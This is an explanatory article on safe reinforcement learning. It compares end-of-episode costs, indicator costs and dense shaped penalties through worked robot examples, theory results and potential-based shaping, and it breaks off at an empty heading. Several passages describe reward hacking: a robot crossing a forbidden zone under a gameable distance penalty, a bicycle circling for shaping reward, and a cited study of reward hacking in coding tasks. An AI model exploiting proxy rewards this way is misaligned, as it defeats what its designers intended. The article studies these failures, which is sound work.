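# End-of-episode costs and dense shaped penalties in safe reinforcement learning

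## How an agent is charged for breaking a safety rule

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing at its task. Over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds rules that the agent must follow. For example, a car must not hit other cars, and a robot arm must not strike a person. Sometimes the rules also apply during training. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) gives the example of robots that work around people, which should never injure anyone while they are still exploring.

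Designers commonly enforce such a rule by giving the agent a second number, the cost, when it breaks the rule. They can apply the cost once, at the end of the attempt, or in many small amounts along the way. This choice affects both how fast the agent learns and what it learns.

An episode, or trajectory, is one run of the agent from a starting state to an end, recorded as a sequence of states and actions. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state, and is now usually a neural network. A critic is a learned estimate of the future reward or cost from a given state. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes the usual arrangement in safe reinforcement learning, which has one critic for reward and another for cost because the two are tracked separately.

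### The limit and the price

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on the history before them.) The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d,$$

where

$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

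Here $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, $\tau$ is an episode, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the episodes the policy produces, and $d$ is the limit the designer sets. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later amounts count for less.

The practical meaning of the limit depends on the cost. *SafeExplorer* (2026), a paper on simulated walking robots, sets a cost of 1 for an episode that ends with the robot in an unhealthy state, a cost of 0 for any other episode, and a limit of 0.05. Leaving discounting aside, the expected cost is the probability of ending in an unhealthy state, so the limit allows this in an average of one episode in twenty. The formula doesn't forbid any particular violation, which is why *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) calls the guarantee statistical. A limit of zero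 is the exception, because costs are never negative in this setting and their average can be zero only if practically every episode is free of violations. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) notes that meeting a zero limit exactly amounts to safety in every state.

Most algorithms don't attack the constrained problem head on. They fold the limit into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$:

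$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

The multiplier acts as a price on cost, and training alternates between two moves. The policy improves at the current price; then the price itself changes, by the rule

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big),$$

with $\eta$ a step size. If the agent runs over its limit the price goes up, and if it has room to spare the price comes down. Bista describes how the price reaches single actions: the policy update scores each one by $A_R-\lambda A_C$, where $A_R$ is how much more reward than usual the action promises in that state and $A_C$ how much more cost.

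### One run, charged three ways

Suppose a robot crosses a room in 100 steps. Part of the floor is a forbidden zone, and the robot enters a corner of the zone at step 60 and is out again at step 61.

Suppose a robot enters a forbidden zone at step 60 of a 100-step episode. A terminal cost assigns 0 for the first 99 steps and 1 at step 100, and it would do the same if the robot had entered the zone at step 5 or step 95. An indicator cost assigns 1 at each step that breaks the rule and 0 at every other step, so the robot receives the cost at step 60.

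The third option is a dense shaped penalty, which the robot pays at most steps or at least at many of them, usually for getting near a violation. He and colleagues give a formula for one that charges every approach:

$$c_t=\max\big(\ell_{t-1}-\ell_t,\;0\big),$$

where $\ell_t$ is the distance from the robot to the nearest forbidden place at step $t$. Say the robot starts 3 metres from the zone and closes in by 5 centimetres a step. It pays 0.05 at each of the first sixty steps, and nothing once it is moving away.

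| Signal | Steps 1–59 | Step 60 | Steps 61–99 | Step 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Indicator cost | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Distance penalty | 0.05 each | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The terminal and indicator totals are equal here only because the robot left the zone immediately. If it had stayed for five steps, the indicator cost would have been 5 and the terminal cost would still have been 1. Discounting also makes the totals differ. With $\gamma=0.99$, a cost of 1 at step 60 is about 0.55 when discounted to the start of the episode, and the same cost at step 100 is about 0.37.

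A cost can be sparse without being terminal. The indicator cost is zero at 99 steps out of 100, but it marks the exact step of the violation. *TraCeS* (2025) covers an intermediate case, learning a safety signal from labels on whole stretches of behaviour. It relies mainly on labels at a few checkpoints along each run and treats a single label at the end as a stricter special case. If an observer reports at steps 25, 50, 75 and 100 whether the robot has broken the rule so far, and the answers are no, no, yes and yes, the violation must lie between steps 51 and 75.

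Terminal and indicator costs can also coincide. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) studies a supervisor who halts the run at the first unsafe move. In the room, the episode would then end at step 60 with a cost of 1, so the label would show when the violation happened. But Gelo and colleagues stress that such a label carries no direct information about which earlier actions led to the violation. For example, the robot may have taken the wrong heading at step 40 and been moving too fast to turn by step 59.

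Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions caused a later result. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and van Hasselt, 2023) describes it as learning how much an action influences an outcome from a finite amount of experience. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) uses the textbook example of chess, where the player gets +1, 0 or −1 when the game ends, and a win is hardly ever due to the last move alone.

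The critic handles much of this credit assignment. In the simplest version, the robot receives a cost of 1 at step 60, and the cost critic raises its estimate for the state just before. On a later run, that higher estimate raises the one before it, and so on, until the estimate is high where the robot first turned towards the zone. Under a terminal cost, the same process starts at step 100 and has to work back through forty steps that played no part in the violation before it reaches step 60.

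Sample efficiency describes how few episodes or steps an agent needs to reach a given performance. It matters most on real machines, where each new attempt takes time, causes wear and requires a reset (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026, *Physical AI*).

### Why a fixed fine is not a limit

A designer could drop the limit $d$ and instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward, say 100 points for each collision. Bista warns against treating this as a constraint. The agent may still collide if it expects more reward elsewhere, if the designer has set the penalty on the wrong scale, or if the agent's value estimates are poor in unfamiliar states. OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, a set of test environments for constrained agents, came with the example of a car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving is profitable despite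 the fines.

In the room example, suppose the robot gets a reward of 200 for a shortcut that clips the zone and 80 for a longer route that obeys the rule. With a penalty of 100, the shortcut still yields 100, so the robot breaks the rule in every episode. If the penalty is 130, the shortcut yields only 70 and the robot never takes it. The robot's choice changes at a penalty of 120, but the designer can't know that number beforehand.

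Now suppose the designer sets a limit of 0.05 on the terminal cost and lets the penalty adjust, starting at 100 with a step size of 10. While the robot keeps taking the shortcut, each update adds 9.5 to the penalty. After three updates the penalty is 128.5, and the robot changes route. Each update then subtracts 0.5 until the penalty falls below 120 and the robot takes the shortcut again. One round of violations raises the penalty by 9.5, and it takes nineteen rounds without violations to bring it back down. The robot therefore ends up breaking the rule in one round out of twenty, which is exactly the rate the limit allows.

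That arithmetic assumes that the robot finds its best route immediately after every change in the penalty weight, which is unrealistic in actual training. Bista notes that a weight that reacts too slowly leaves the agent over its limit, while one that reacts too strongly makes it overcautious, and that violations can continue while the weight is still adapting.

No fixed penalty would have produced the one-in-twenty result. Below 120 the robot always takes the shortcut, above 120 it never does, and at exactly 120 it has no reason to prefer either. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove something similar for a small problem in one variable: minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit $\epsilon$ that lies between 0 and 1. The answer is $x=\arcsin\epsilon$. If the limit is replaced with a fixed penalty, so that the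 quantity to minimise is $\cos x+c\sin x$, no value of $c$ gives this answer. For $c$ below 1 the minimum is at $\pi/2$, which breaks the limit. For $c$ above 1 it is at 0, which keeps $\sin x$ below the limit but makes $\cos x$ larger than necessary. Adjusting $c$ during optimisation does find the right point, although in their experiments this needed a well-damped update rule.

Ramirez and colleagues describe the fixed penalty as the special case of the Lagrangian method in which the multiplier's step size is zero. They also object that fixed penalties weaken accountability, which may matter more outside the laboratory. Relaxing a stated limit visibly changes the problem, whereas lowering a penalty coefficient can pass for routine tuning. They grant that penalties suit soft preferences and that constrained problems can be hard to solve.

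The same weakness appears in tutoring software. *MC-CPO* (2026) considers a reward for student engagement with fixed penalties for harm to learning. It notes that when engagement outweighs the penalties, the best policy under that reward may keep exploiting it.

### How often, and whether it measures the right thing

An adaptive penalty weight sets how heavily the agent is penalized for a violation, but it doesn't ensure that the cost signal measures violations. Whether the signal measures violations is a separate question from how often it arrives, though discussions of sparse and dense signals often conflate the two.

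Under the distance penalty, a robot that passes half a metre from the zone is penalised 2.5, even though it has broken no rule. One that keeps two metres away is penalised 1, and one that never leaves its starting place is penalised 0. He and colleagues call this cost very conservative because it penalises any step that brings the agent closer to a hazard. If the designer's rule was only "stay out", the penalty may have changed which policy is best, because a long detour or not crossing at all can now score better than a short path that stays outside the zone.

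Objective bias occurs when adding a training signal to the intended objective changes which policy is best. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) says that optimising anything other than the actual objective usually introduces some bias, which can sometimes help an agent generalise. But one family of signals, potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged, as *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes.

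Reward hacking is worse than a wide detour. In the terms of *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), the agent performs well by a proxy reward, here the training signal, and poorly by the true reward, which reflects what the designer wanted. The distance penalty allows this. Suppose the software records a distance of zero everywhere inside the zone. A robot that enters at step 60 and stays inside for forty steps then receives a penalty of 3, no more than one that clips the corner, and only 0.5 more than the robot that obeyed the rule and passed half a metre away. If driving straight through saves enough time, the robot that does so scores higher than the one that stayed outside.

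A terminal check can be wrong as well. If it looks only at where the robot has stopped, the run that crossed the zone at step 60 passes. All four combinations are possible:

| | Measures the right thing | Measures the wrong thing |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives once, at the end | A reliable log of the whole path, read after step 100, shows whether the robot entered the zone | A check of the robot's final position misses the entry at step 60 |
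| Arrives at many steps | Small charges track each move's real contribution to entering the zone | Charges for nearness fall on a lawful path along the edge |

The top right-hand cell has a counterpart in language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) observes that coarse rewards can leave a model right for the wrong reasons. Changing only the frequency of rewards does not necessarily help either. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compared all-or-nothing scores with partial credit on coding tasks and found about the same final level of hacking under both.

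Whether a designer can fill the lower left-hand cell depends largely on what the sensors can detect. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot washing a cup. Software can compute the distance to the cup from the objects' positions, but determining whether the cup is clean requires another kind of evidence, so a reward based only on distances does not ensure that the cup is clean.

A terminal cost is easier to design than a dense signal but harder to learn from. The designer has to get only one yes-or-no judgement right, but the agent has to work out which of a hundred actions was at fault. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends dense progress rewards when successful runs are rare, because they make credit assignment easier, but warns that every term in a reward creates an incentive. A wrong sign, a poor scale or a forgotten failure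 condition can give the agent high returns for a task it has not done.

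## What an end-of-episode signal costs in samples

Once a policy is reasonably safe, a terminal cost is zero in most episodes, and that alone makes it slow to learn from. Suppose two policies for the room-crossing robot break the rule in 1% and 2% of episodes, and the designer wants to tell them apart from one label per episode. The usual error rates are a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference. With those, the standard formula for comparing two proportions requires

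$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big(0.01\times0.99+0.02\times0.98\big)}{(0.02-0.01)^2}\approx 2{,}300$$

episodes from each policy. For rates of 0.1% and 0.2% the figure is about 23,500.

Training algorithms don't run this test, but their updates rely on the same evidence. A batch of 100 episodes contains no violations 13% of the time under the 2% policy and 37% of the time under the 1% policy. Every episode in such a batch has the same cost, so the costs provide no basis for distinguishing riskier actions from safer ones. The problem gets worse as training succeeds. A robot that breaks the rule often produces plenty of signal, but once its violation rate is close to a low limit, it may run for hours between violations.

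An indicator cost doesn't help here, because it is nonzero in exactly the same episodes as the end-of-episode cost. A dense penalty can reduce the number of episodes needed. Suppose the robot passes within 10 centimetres of the zone in 20% of episodes under the safer policy and in 40% under the other. The same formula then gives 79 episodes per policy, a nearly thirtyfold reduction. That reduction depends entirely on close passes doubling when violations double, an assumption that would need to be checked.

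Long episodes weaken the signal further. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost 1,000 steps away is weighted by only $0.99^{1000}\approx0.00004$. For that cost to weigh as much at the first step as one unit of immediate reward, the multiplier $\lambda$ would have to be about 23,000, and the same multiplier would apply ten steps from the end, where the cost is barely discounted. The cost limit also becomes ineffective, because an agent that broke the rule in every 1,000-step episode would have a discounted expected cost of 0.00004, far below a limit of 0.05. A designer can leave the cost undiscounted or raise the discount factor to 0.999, which increases the weight to 0.37, but the critic must then make noisier estimates of sums over a thousand steps or more.

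Credit assignment further increases the number of episodes needed. The simplest policy-gradient methods multiply the update for every action in an episode by the same terminal number. After a run with a cost of 1, the update makes all hundred of the robot's actions less likely, including the harmless ones. The harmless actions recover only because they also occur in runs with a cost of 0, and it takes many episodes for the updates to average out.

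### A yes-or-no label against a total

How much a learner loses by getting only one number per episode depends on what kind of number it is. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) divided each episode of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments and gave the learner one label per segment. They measured regret, the total reward a learner misses by not playing the best policy from the first episode. When each label was the sum of the segment's rewards plus noise, the number of segments hardly affected regret, so one total at the end was nearly as good as a reward at every step.

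With a yes-or-no label, the regret bound contains the factor

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\Big),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward a step can bring. For 100 steps and an $r_{\max}$ of 0.1, the factor is about 148 with one label per episode, 3.5 with four and 1.6 with ten. A nearly matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid the exponential. The reason is that the chance of a "yes" follows an S-shaped curve in the segment's total reward. Over a long segment the total can land far out on the curve, where it is flat, and the label is then almost always "yes" or almost always "no" whatever the agent does.

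In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that the same contrast holds for large state spaces described by a list of features. They also found that, under the usual analysis, cutting an episode at well-chosen points did no better than cutting it into equal parts.

These results are stated for rewards, but both papers allow negative rewards, so the same math applies to costs. A terminal cost that records only whether a violation occurred is a yes-or-no label. If the monitor can count the steps spent in the forbidden zone, the learner should learn much more from that count than from a 1. The results don't fit this case exactly, because Du and colleagues' label is random, with probabilities that vary smoothly with the total, whereas a safety label jumps to 1 at the first violation.

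### When one number per episode is enough

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives the most general analysis of the question. The learner sees every state and action. Under process feedback it also receives a reward for each of the $H$ steps, whereas under outcome feedback it receives a single number whose average is the sum of those rewards. The goal is the same in both cases, so any difference in the number of episodes needed comes from the feedback.

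Their main result is favourable. An algorithm with outcome feedback alone finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best after roughly

$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,d\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, leaving out logarithmic factors. Here $d$ measures how many parameters the learner's models have (it is no longer the cost limit), and total reward lies between 0 and 1. The remaining term, coverability, is

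$$C_{\text{cov}}=\min_{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_H}\;\max_{\pi,\,h,\,s,\,a}\;\frac{p^{\pi}_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)},$$

where $p^{\pi}_h(s,a)$ is the chance that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and $\mu_h$ is one fixed mixture of situations that must serve for all policies. If every policy passes through the same corridor, a single mixture represents them all and coverability is small. If a thousand policies lead to a thousand different rooms, no mixture can give every room more than a thousandth of its weight, so coverability is at least 1,000.

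The algorithm collects data in a way that lets it estimate each step's contribution from episode totals. In each round, it picks the value function and reward model that predict the highest return while still fitting the totals seen so far. It then runs the resulting policy $H$ times, switching to a fixed reference policy after the first step in one run, after the second in the next, and so on. Runs that switch after step 40 and after step 41 differ on average only because the new policy chooses the 41st action in the latter, so comparing their totals isolates that action's contribution.

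Chen and colleagues say this matches the bound for a comparable per-step algorithm up to a factor of about $H$, and they call the two kinds of feedback almost statistically equivalent. But for a 100-step episode, a factor of $H$ is 100, although the real gap could be smaller because the comparison is between two upper bounds. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) studied the related setting of learning from a fixed set of recorded runs. They proved that having one label per run adds a factor of $H$ that no algorithm can avoid. Their hard case has two actions and no randomness in its state transitions, so the loss comes from combining $H$ rewards into one number.

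The favourable bound requires the learner's models to be rich enough to contain the true reward and value functions, and to stay accurate through the backward calculation of values. The optimisation in each round also takes too much computation to run as written. For environments with deterministic transitions, Chen and colleagues give a simpler method that treats the reward for a step as the drop in value from one state to the next. It needs no separate reward model and only one episode per round. They also extend the main algorithm to comparisons between pairs of runs, with a bound of the same order.

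### Two steps that defeat it

An episode doesn't have to be long for outcome feedback to fail. Chen and colleagues construct a problem with two steps in which the learner knows exactly how actions move it between states. It first picks a direction $a$ from a long list of directions in $d$-dimensional space. One direction on the list, $v$, is the right one, and the learner doesn't know which. Let $x$ be the match between $a$ and $v$, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average rewards at the two steps are

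$$R_1=\tfrac13\big[\max(x-b,\,0)+x+1\big],\qquad R_2=\tfrac13\,(1-x).$$

The threshold $b$ is high enough that no wrong direction on the list exceeds it. The version used to prove the theorem has $b = 2/3$.

| Match $x$ | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perpendicular) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 (fairly close) | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 1 (right) | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |

A learner that sees the second reward can measure how close each guess was, because that reward falls steadily as the match improves. Measuring along $d$ different directions, with repeats to average out the noise, is enough to work out $v$ and takes about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. A learner that sees only totals gets the same average, 0.67, from every wrong guess, however close, because the $x$ in the first reward cancels the $-x$ in the second. It can only try the directions on the list one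 at a time, and the list can hold about $1.5^{d/2}$ of them. That is 58 for $d=20$ and about 640 million for $d=100$, where $d^2$ is 10,000.

This doesn't contradict the favourable bound. Each direction leads to its own second state, so coverability is at least as large as the list.

Cancellation is unlikely to be this exact in a real task, but partial cancellation is fairly common. A robot that cuts close to the zone early may have an easier path later, in which case the total differs only slightly between good and bad early choices.

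The negative result also applies to costs if the outcomes are relabeled. In the proof, the outcome is a coin flip whose mean is the total, so a 1 can stand for an episode without a violation and a 0 for an episode with one. Each wrong direction then causes a violation in one episode in three on average, and the right direction in two in nine. Under a limit of 0.25, only the right direction is acceptable, and a terminal cost does not guide the search for it.

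Chen and colleagues' positive result is harder to transfer to constrained problems because their algorithm looks for the best policy under one objective. A constrained problem has two, and its solution may be a mixture of policies, like the robot that takes the shortcut one time in twenty. Theory for constrained problems also commonly assumes richer feedback. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for instance, assumes that the agent observes a noisy cost for each state, action and step, and starts with a policy known to be strictly safe. According to *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025), earlier work found that the minimum number of samples grows faster with episode length when the policy must be strictly safe than when small violations are allowed. None of these papers combines a hard limit with a single label per episode,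 so it remains unclear how many samples that combination requires.

### Guessing the rewards first

An obvious way to use outcome feedback is to split the job in two. The learner fits a model of per-step rewards to the totals, and an ordinary algorithm then trains on the model. Chen and colleagues warn against this and give an example small enough to check by hand. There are two steps with two actions each, and the learner considers two reward models:

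| | First step, either action | Second step, action 1 | Second step, action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Rival model | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Any run that ends with action 2 has a total of 0.39 under both models. If the fitting procedure selects the rival model, the learner rates action 2 as better and keeps choosing it. Only a run with action 1 could reveal the mistake, because the true total is 0.40 and the rival predicts 0.38, but the learner never makes such a run. The loss is only 0.01 per episode, but more episodes don't remove it. The proof requires the fit to break ties in favor of the rival every time.

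Choosing the reward model and the value function together avoids the trap. The true model predicts a value of 0.40 and the rival at most 0.39, so a learner that acts on whichever explanation predicts the highest value, among those still consistent with its data, tries action 1 and learns whether the prediction is right.

The warning applies to any method that converts terminal labels into per-step costs and trains on the result. It may matter more for costs than for rewards. An agent that wrongly assigns a cost to a harmless action will avoid it, and so never collects the cost-free episodes that would correct the error. Optimism is an awkward remedy because it means trying actions that might be dangerous. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) points out that, without further assumptions, an agent can't know that an action is unsafe until it has tried it at least once.

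### What a rough hint is worth

The case for dense signals has theory behind it as well. Three years before Chen and colleagues, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, asked how many samples a hint can save. Their hint is a rough estimate $\tilde V(s)$ of the best total reward still obtainable from each state, $V^*(s)$, and it has to be right to within a factor $\beta$:

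$$\tilde V(s)\;\le\;V^*(s)\;\le\;\beta\,\tilde V(s).$$

Gupta and colleagues built the hint into UCBVI, an exploration algorithm that gives a bonus to actions it has seldom tried. The bonus normally scales with the length of the episode, since in principle any state might lead to that much reward. They scale it by the hint instead, so it shrinks sooner in states that lead to little reward. They also cap the learner's estimate of each state's value at $\beta\tilde V(s)$.

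The cap lets the learner skip states. In the paper's example, an agent starts in the middle of a maze and the goal lies to the right. Without a hint, the agent has to explore nearly the whole maze. Suppose the best route from the start is worth 0.9, the hint for the first square on the left is 0.3, and $\beta$ is 1.5. The left side can then be worth at most 0.45. Once the agent has visited the junction often enough to be sure of this, it stops turning left and never has to explore the squares beyond. With a $\beta$ of 4, the cap would be 1.2, which is above 0.9, so the hint would rule out nothing.

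The leading term of their regret bound therefore depends on the number of states left after this pruning. The pruned region affects the bound mainly through its boundary, the junctions where the agent has to learn not to turn.

In simulated mazes, the shaped algorithm learned faster than plain UCBVI. It gained most in a double corridor with many irrelevant states on one side and least in a single corridor, where there is only one way to go. Hints with a $\beta$ of 1.2 or 1.5 worked about equally well, and very loose hints degraded the results. However, Gupta and colleagues made these hints by randomly distorting the true optimal values, which a designer facing a new task does not have.

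This does not by itself justify dense penalties. Gupta and colleagues use the hint to direct exploration and leave the objective unchanged, whereas a penalty added to the cost becomes part of what the agent optimises. Their condition also suits costs poorly. In a state from which the robot can finish without any violation, the lowest possible future cost is 0, so an estimate that is right to within a factor must be exactly 0. The distance penalty fails this test wherever a lawful path leads towards the zone. A hint about reward alone can mislead the agent too. In the room example, the shortcut was worth 200 and the lawful detour 80, so a good estimate of reward would steer the agent away from the detour it needs.

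### A pole and a string of symbols

In *NFQ2.0*, Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025) compared a shaped and an unshaped cost on a real machine. A motor drives a cart along a rail, and the controller has to swing up a pole hanging from the cart and keep it balanced. Both versions assigned a cost of 1 for hitting the end of the rail, which also ended the episode, and 0.05 per step in a warning strip just before it. Elsewhere, the unshaped version assigned a constant 0.01 per step until the pole was nearly upright and the cart was near the centre. The shaped version lowered the cost gradually as the pole rose, provided the cart was near the centre.

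With the shaped cost, all five training runs succeeded and found their best policy after 93 episodes on average. With the flat cost, one run never got the pole up in 300 episodes, and the other four took 162 on average, ranging from 76 to 234. Controllers trained with the shaped cost swung the pole up about as fast as the others, so the shaping did not measurably worsen them.

Lange and colleagues then kept the flat cost and added one recorded episode from a controller that could already do the task. Two runs with this addition found their best policies after 72 and 107 episodes, about as quickly as with the shaped cost. The flat cost had slowed the search for the upright position but had little effect on learning after that. Five runs and two runs are small samples, but the learning curves support this explanation, since each successful run improved quickly once it had reached the goal by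 chance.

The flat cost arrives at every step rather than at the end of the episode, and the comparison is about finding a goal. The experiment's closest equivalent to a safety rule is the end of the rail, which the controller typically hit between six and twelve times in a whole training run, and more often without the warning strip. This cost was sparse but easy to learn from, because an untrained controller hits the end in most of its first episodes and the cost arrives at the moment of impact. A violation that happens once in a thousand runs and is labeled only at the end has neither advantage.

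A per-step penalty can also make crashing attractive, because a crash stops the penalties. Lange and colleagues checked for this. At their discount factor of 0.98, a penalty of 0.01 per step adds up to at most 0.5, which is less than the penalty of 1 for a crash.

In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) measured how errors grow with output length when the reward comes only at the end. A small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, had to reverse a string written in a two-symbol alphabet. It scored 1 if the whole string was right and 0 otherwise. Kaddour compared a new training method, TPO, with two widely used ones, PPO and GRPO. TPO and GRPO made eight attempts at each prompt and compared them with one another, which gives no training signal when all eight fail. The table gives the percentage of strings with any mistake after 2,000 rounds of training.

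| Method | 7 symbols | 8 symbols | 9 symbols | 10 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPO | 6.9 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| GRPO | 14.5 | 27.6 | 30.0 | 50.4 |
| PPO | 12.0 | 26.3 | 90.6 | over 95 |

When the sequence grew from 7 to 10 symbols, PPO went from 12% error to almost complete failure. First successes are eight times rarer at the longer length, because a random guess is right once in 1,024 tries instead of once in 128. TPO, which turns the scores of the eight attempts into target probabilities and fits the model to them, held steady. The learning algorithm can therefore compensate for much of what the signal lacks. But in a second set of runs that gave each method the same total number of attempts, TPO's error also rose, from 1.8% at length 7 to 19% at length 10.

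Partial credit made the task much easier. When the score was the fraction of symbols in the right place, all three methods reached 1% wrong symbols at length 10, TPO in 58 training steps and the others in about 900. At that rate, roughly one string in ten contains a mistake, which is still far better than GRPO and PPO did with the terminal score. The runs with partial credit also compared alternatives at each position, so the score doesn't account for all of the gain.

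Ren and Xie prove that for tasks of this kind, where an attempt counts only if every step succeeds, a learner with recorded runs and one label per run may need a number of runs that grows as $2^H$, which is about a million for 20 steps. A safety rule has the same form, since a run is clean only if every step is clean. The starting point usually differs, though. In Kaddour's model, nearly every attempt fails at first, and a failure does not show which symbol was wrong. A robot that already keeps the rule 99% of the time gets mostly clean labels, and if the rule depends only on the state and action at each step, each clean label shows that every step in its run was safe. The remaining difficulties are the other 1% and the thousands of episodes it takes to notice that the rate has changed.

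## The bicycle that learned to circle, and when shaping leaves the goal unchanged

The standard example of a dense reward gone wrong is a simulated bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. An untrained rider will practically never cover that distance by chance, so they added a reward for riding towards the goal, but no penalty for riding away from it. In their first experiments, the agent therefore earned reward by riding in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

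On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the bicycle gets 60 metres closer to the goal during half of each lap and 60 metres farther away during the other half. If the bonus was proportional to the distance gained, about seventeen laps earned as much as riding all the way to the goal, and the bicycle could keep circling until the episode ended.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the problem to a row of four positions with a goal at the end. Every step, forward or backward, gives a reward of −1, except the step into the goal, which gives 100. There is no discounting. Suppose the designer first adds a bonus of 3 for each forward step before the last, and later adds a penalty of 3 for each backward step.

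| Move | True reward | With the bonus | With the bonus and the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward and back | −2 | +1 | −2 |

With the bonus alone, going forward and straight back earns 1, although the true reward is −2. Riding directly to the goal earns 106, but each forward-and-back pair adds another 1, so the agent can always earn more by delaying its arrival. The penalty for moving back cancels the bonus, so the pair earns its true reward of −2 again.

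Discounting can hide the mistake. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the bonus alone, shuttling forever is worth about 51 and the direct ride about 103, so the best policy still goes to the goal. At 0.999, shuttling is worth about 501 and the direct ride 106. A designer who raises the discount factor to give rare, late costs more weight could bring the circling back.

The repaired signal is the same as giving each position a height (0, 3, 6 and 9, with the goal also at 9) and rewarding the agent for the change in height. The direct ride now scores 106 instead of its true total of 97, and a ride with one forward-and-back detour scores 104 instead of 95. Every ride that reaches the goal scores 9 more than its true total, so the differences between these rides stay the same.

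### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this repair works in general. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the term

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The rewards $R+F$ and $R$ then have the same optimal policies. This holds for any bounded potential, even a badly chosen one, but episodes that end require an extra condition on the last state.

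The proof is short. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the most reward the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits that amount into the next reward and the best that can follow:

$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\Big].$$

Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, and add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the brackets:

$$Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(s,a,s')+\underbrace{\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)}_{F}+\gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a')-\Phi(s')\big)\Big].$$

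Now write $\hat Q(s,a)$ for $Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)$:

$$\hat Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(s,a,s')+F(s,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a')\Big].$$

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped problem. With a discount factor below 1, it has only one solution, so $\hat Q$ gives the shaped problem's optimal values. In any state, $\hat Q$ and $Q^*$ differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action, so the best action is the same in both problems.

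Klassen notes that the same subtraction works for any fixed policy, whose value from state $s$ falls by $\Phi(s)$. All policies lose the same amount from a given start state, so the gaps between them don't change and a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. This also matters for constrained problems, where the solution is often a policy that would not be optimal for the reward alone.

Loops can earn shaping reward, but no policy can raise its total by looping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) corrects the summary people sometimes give of this result, that "a loop earns no shaping reward". With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that stands still in a state with a potential of −10 receives $-9.9+10=0.1$ at every step, which looks like the bicycle's bonus. Received forever, that reward has a discounted value of 10, but an agent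 that goes from there to a goal with a potential of 0 also collects a discounted 10 on the way.

### Why no other form is always safe

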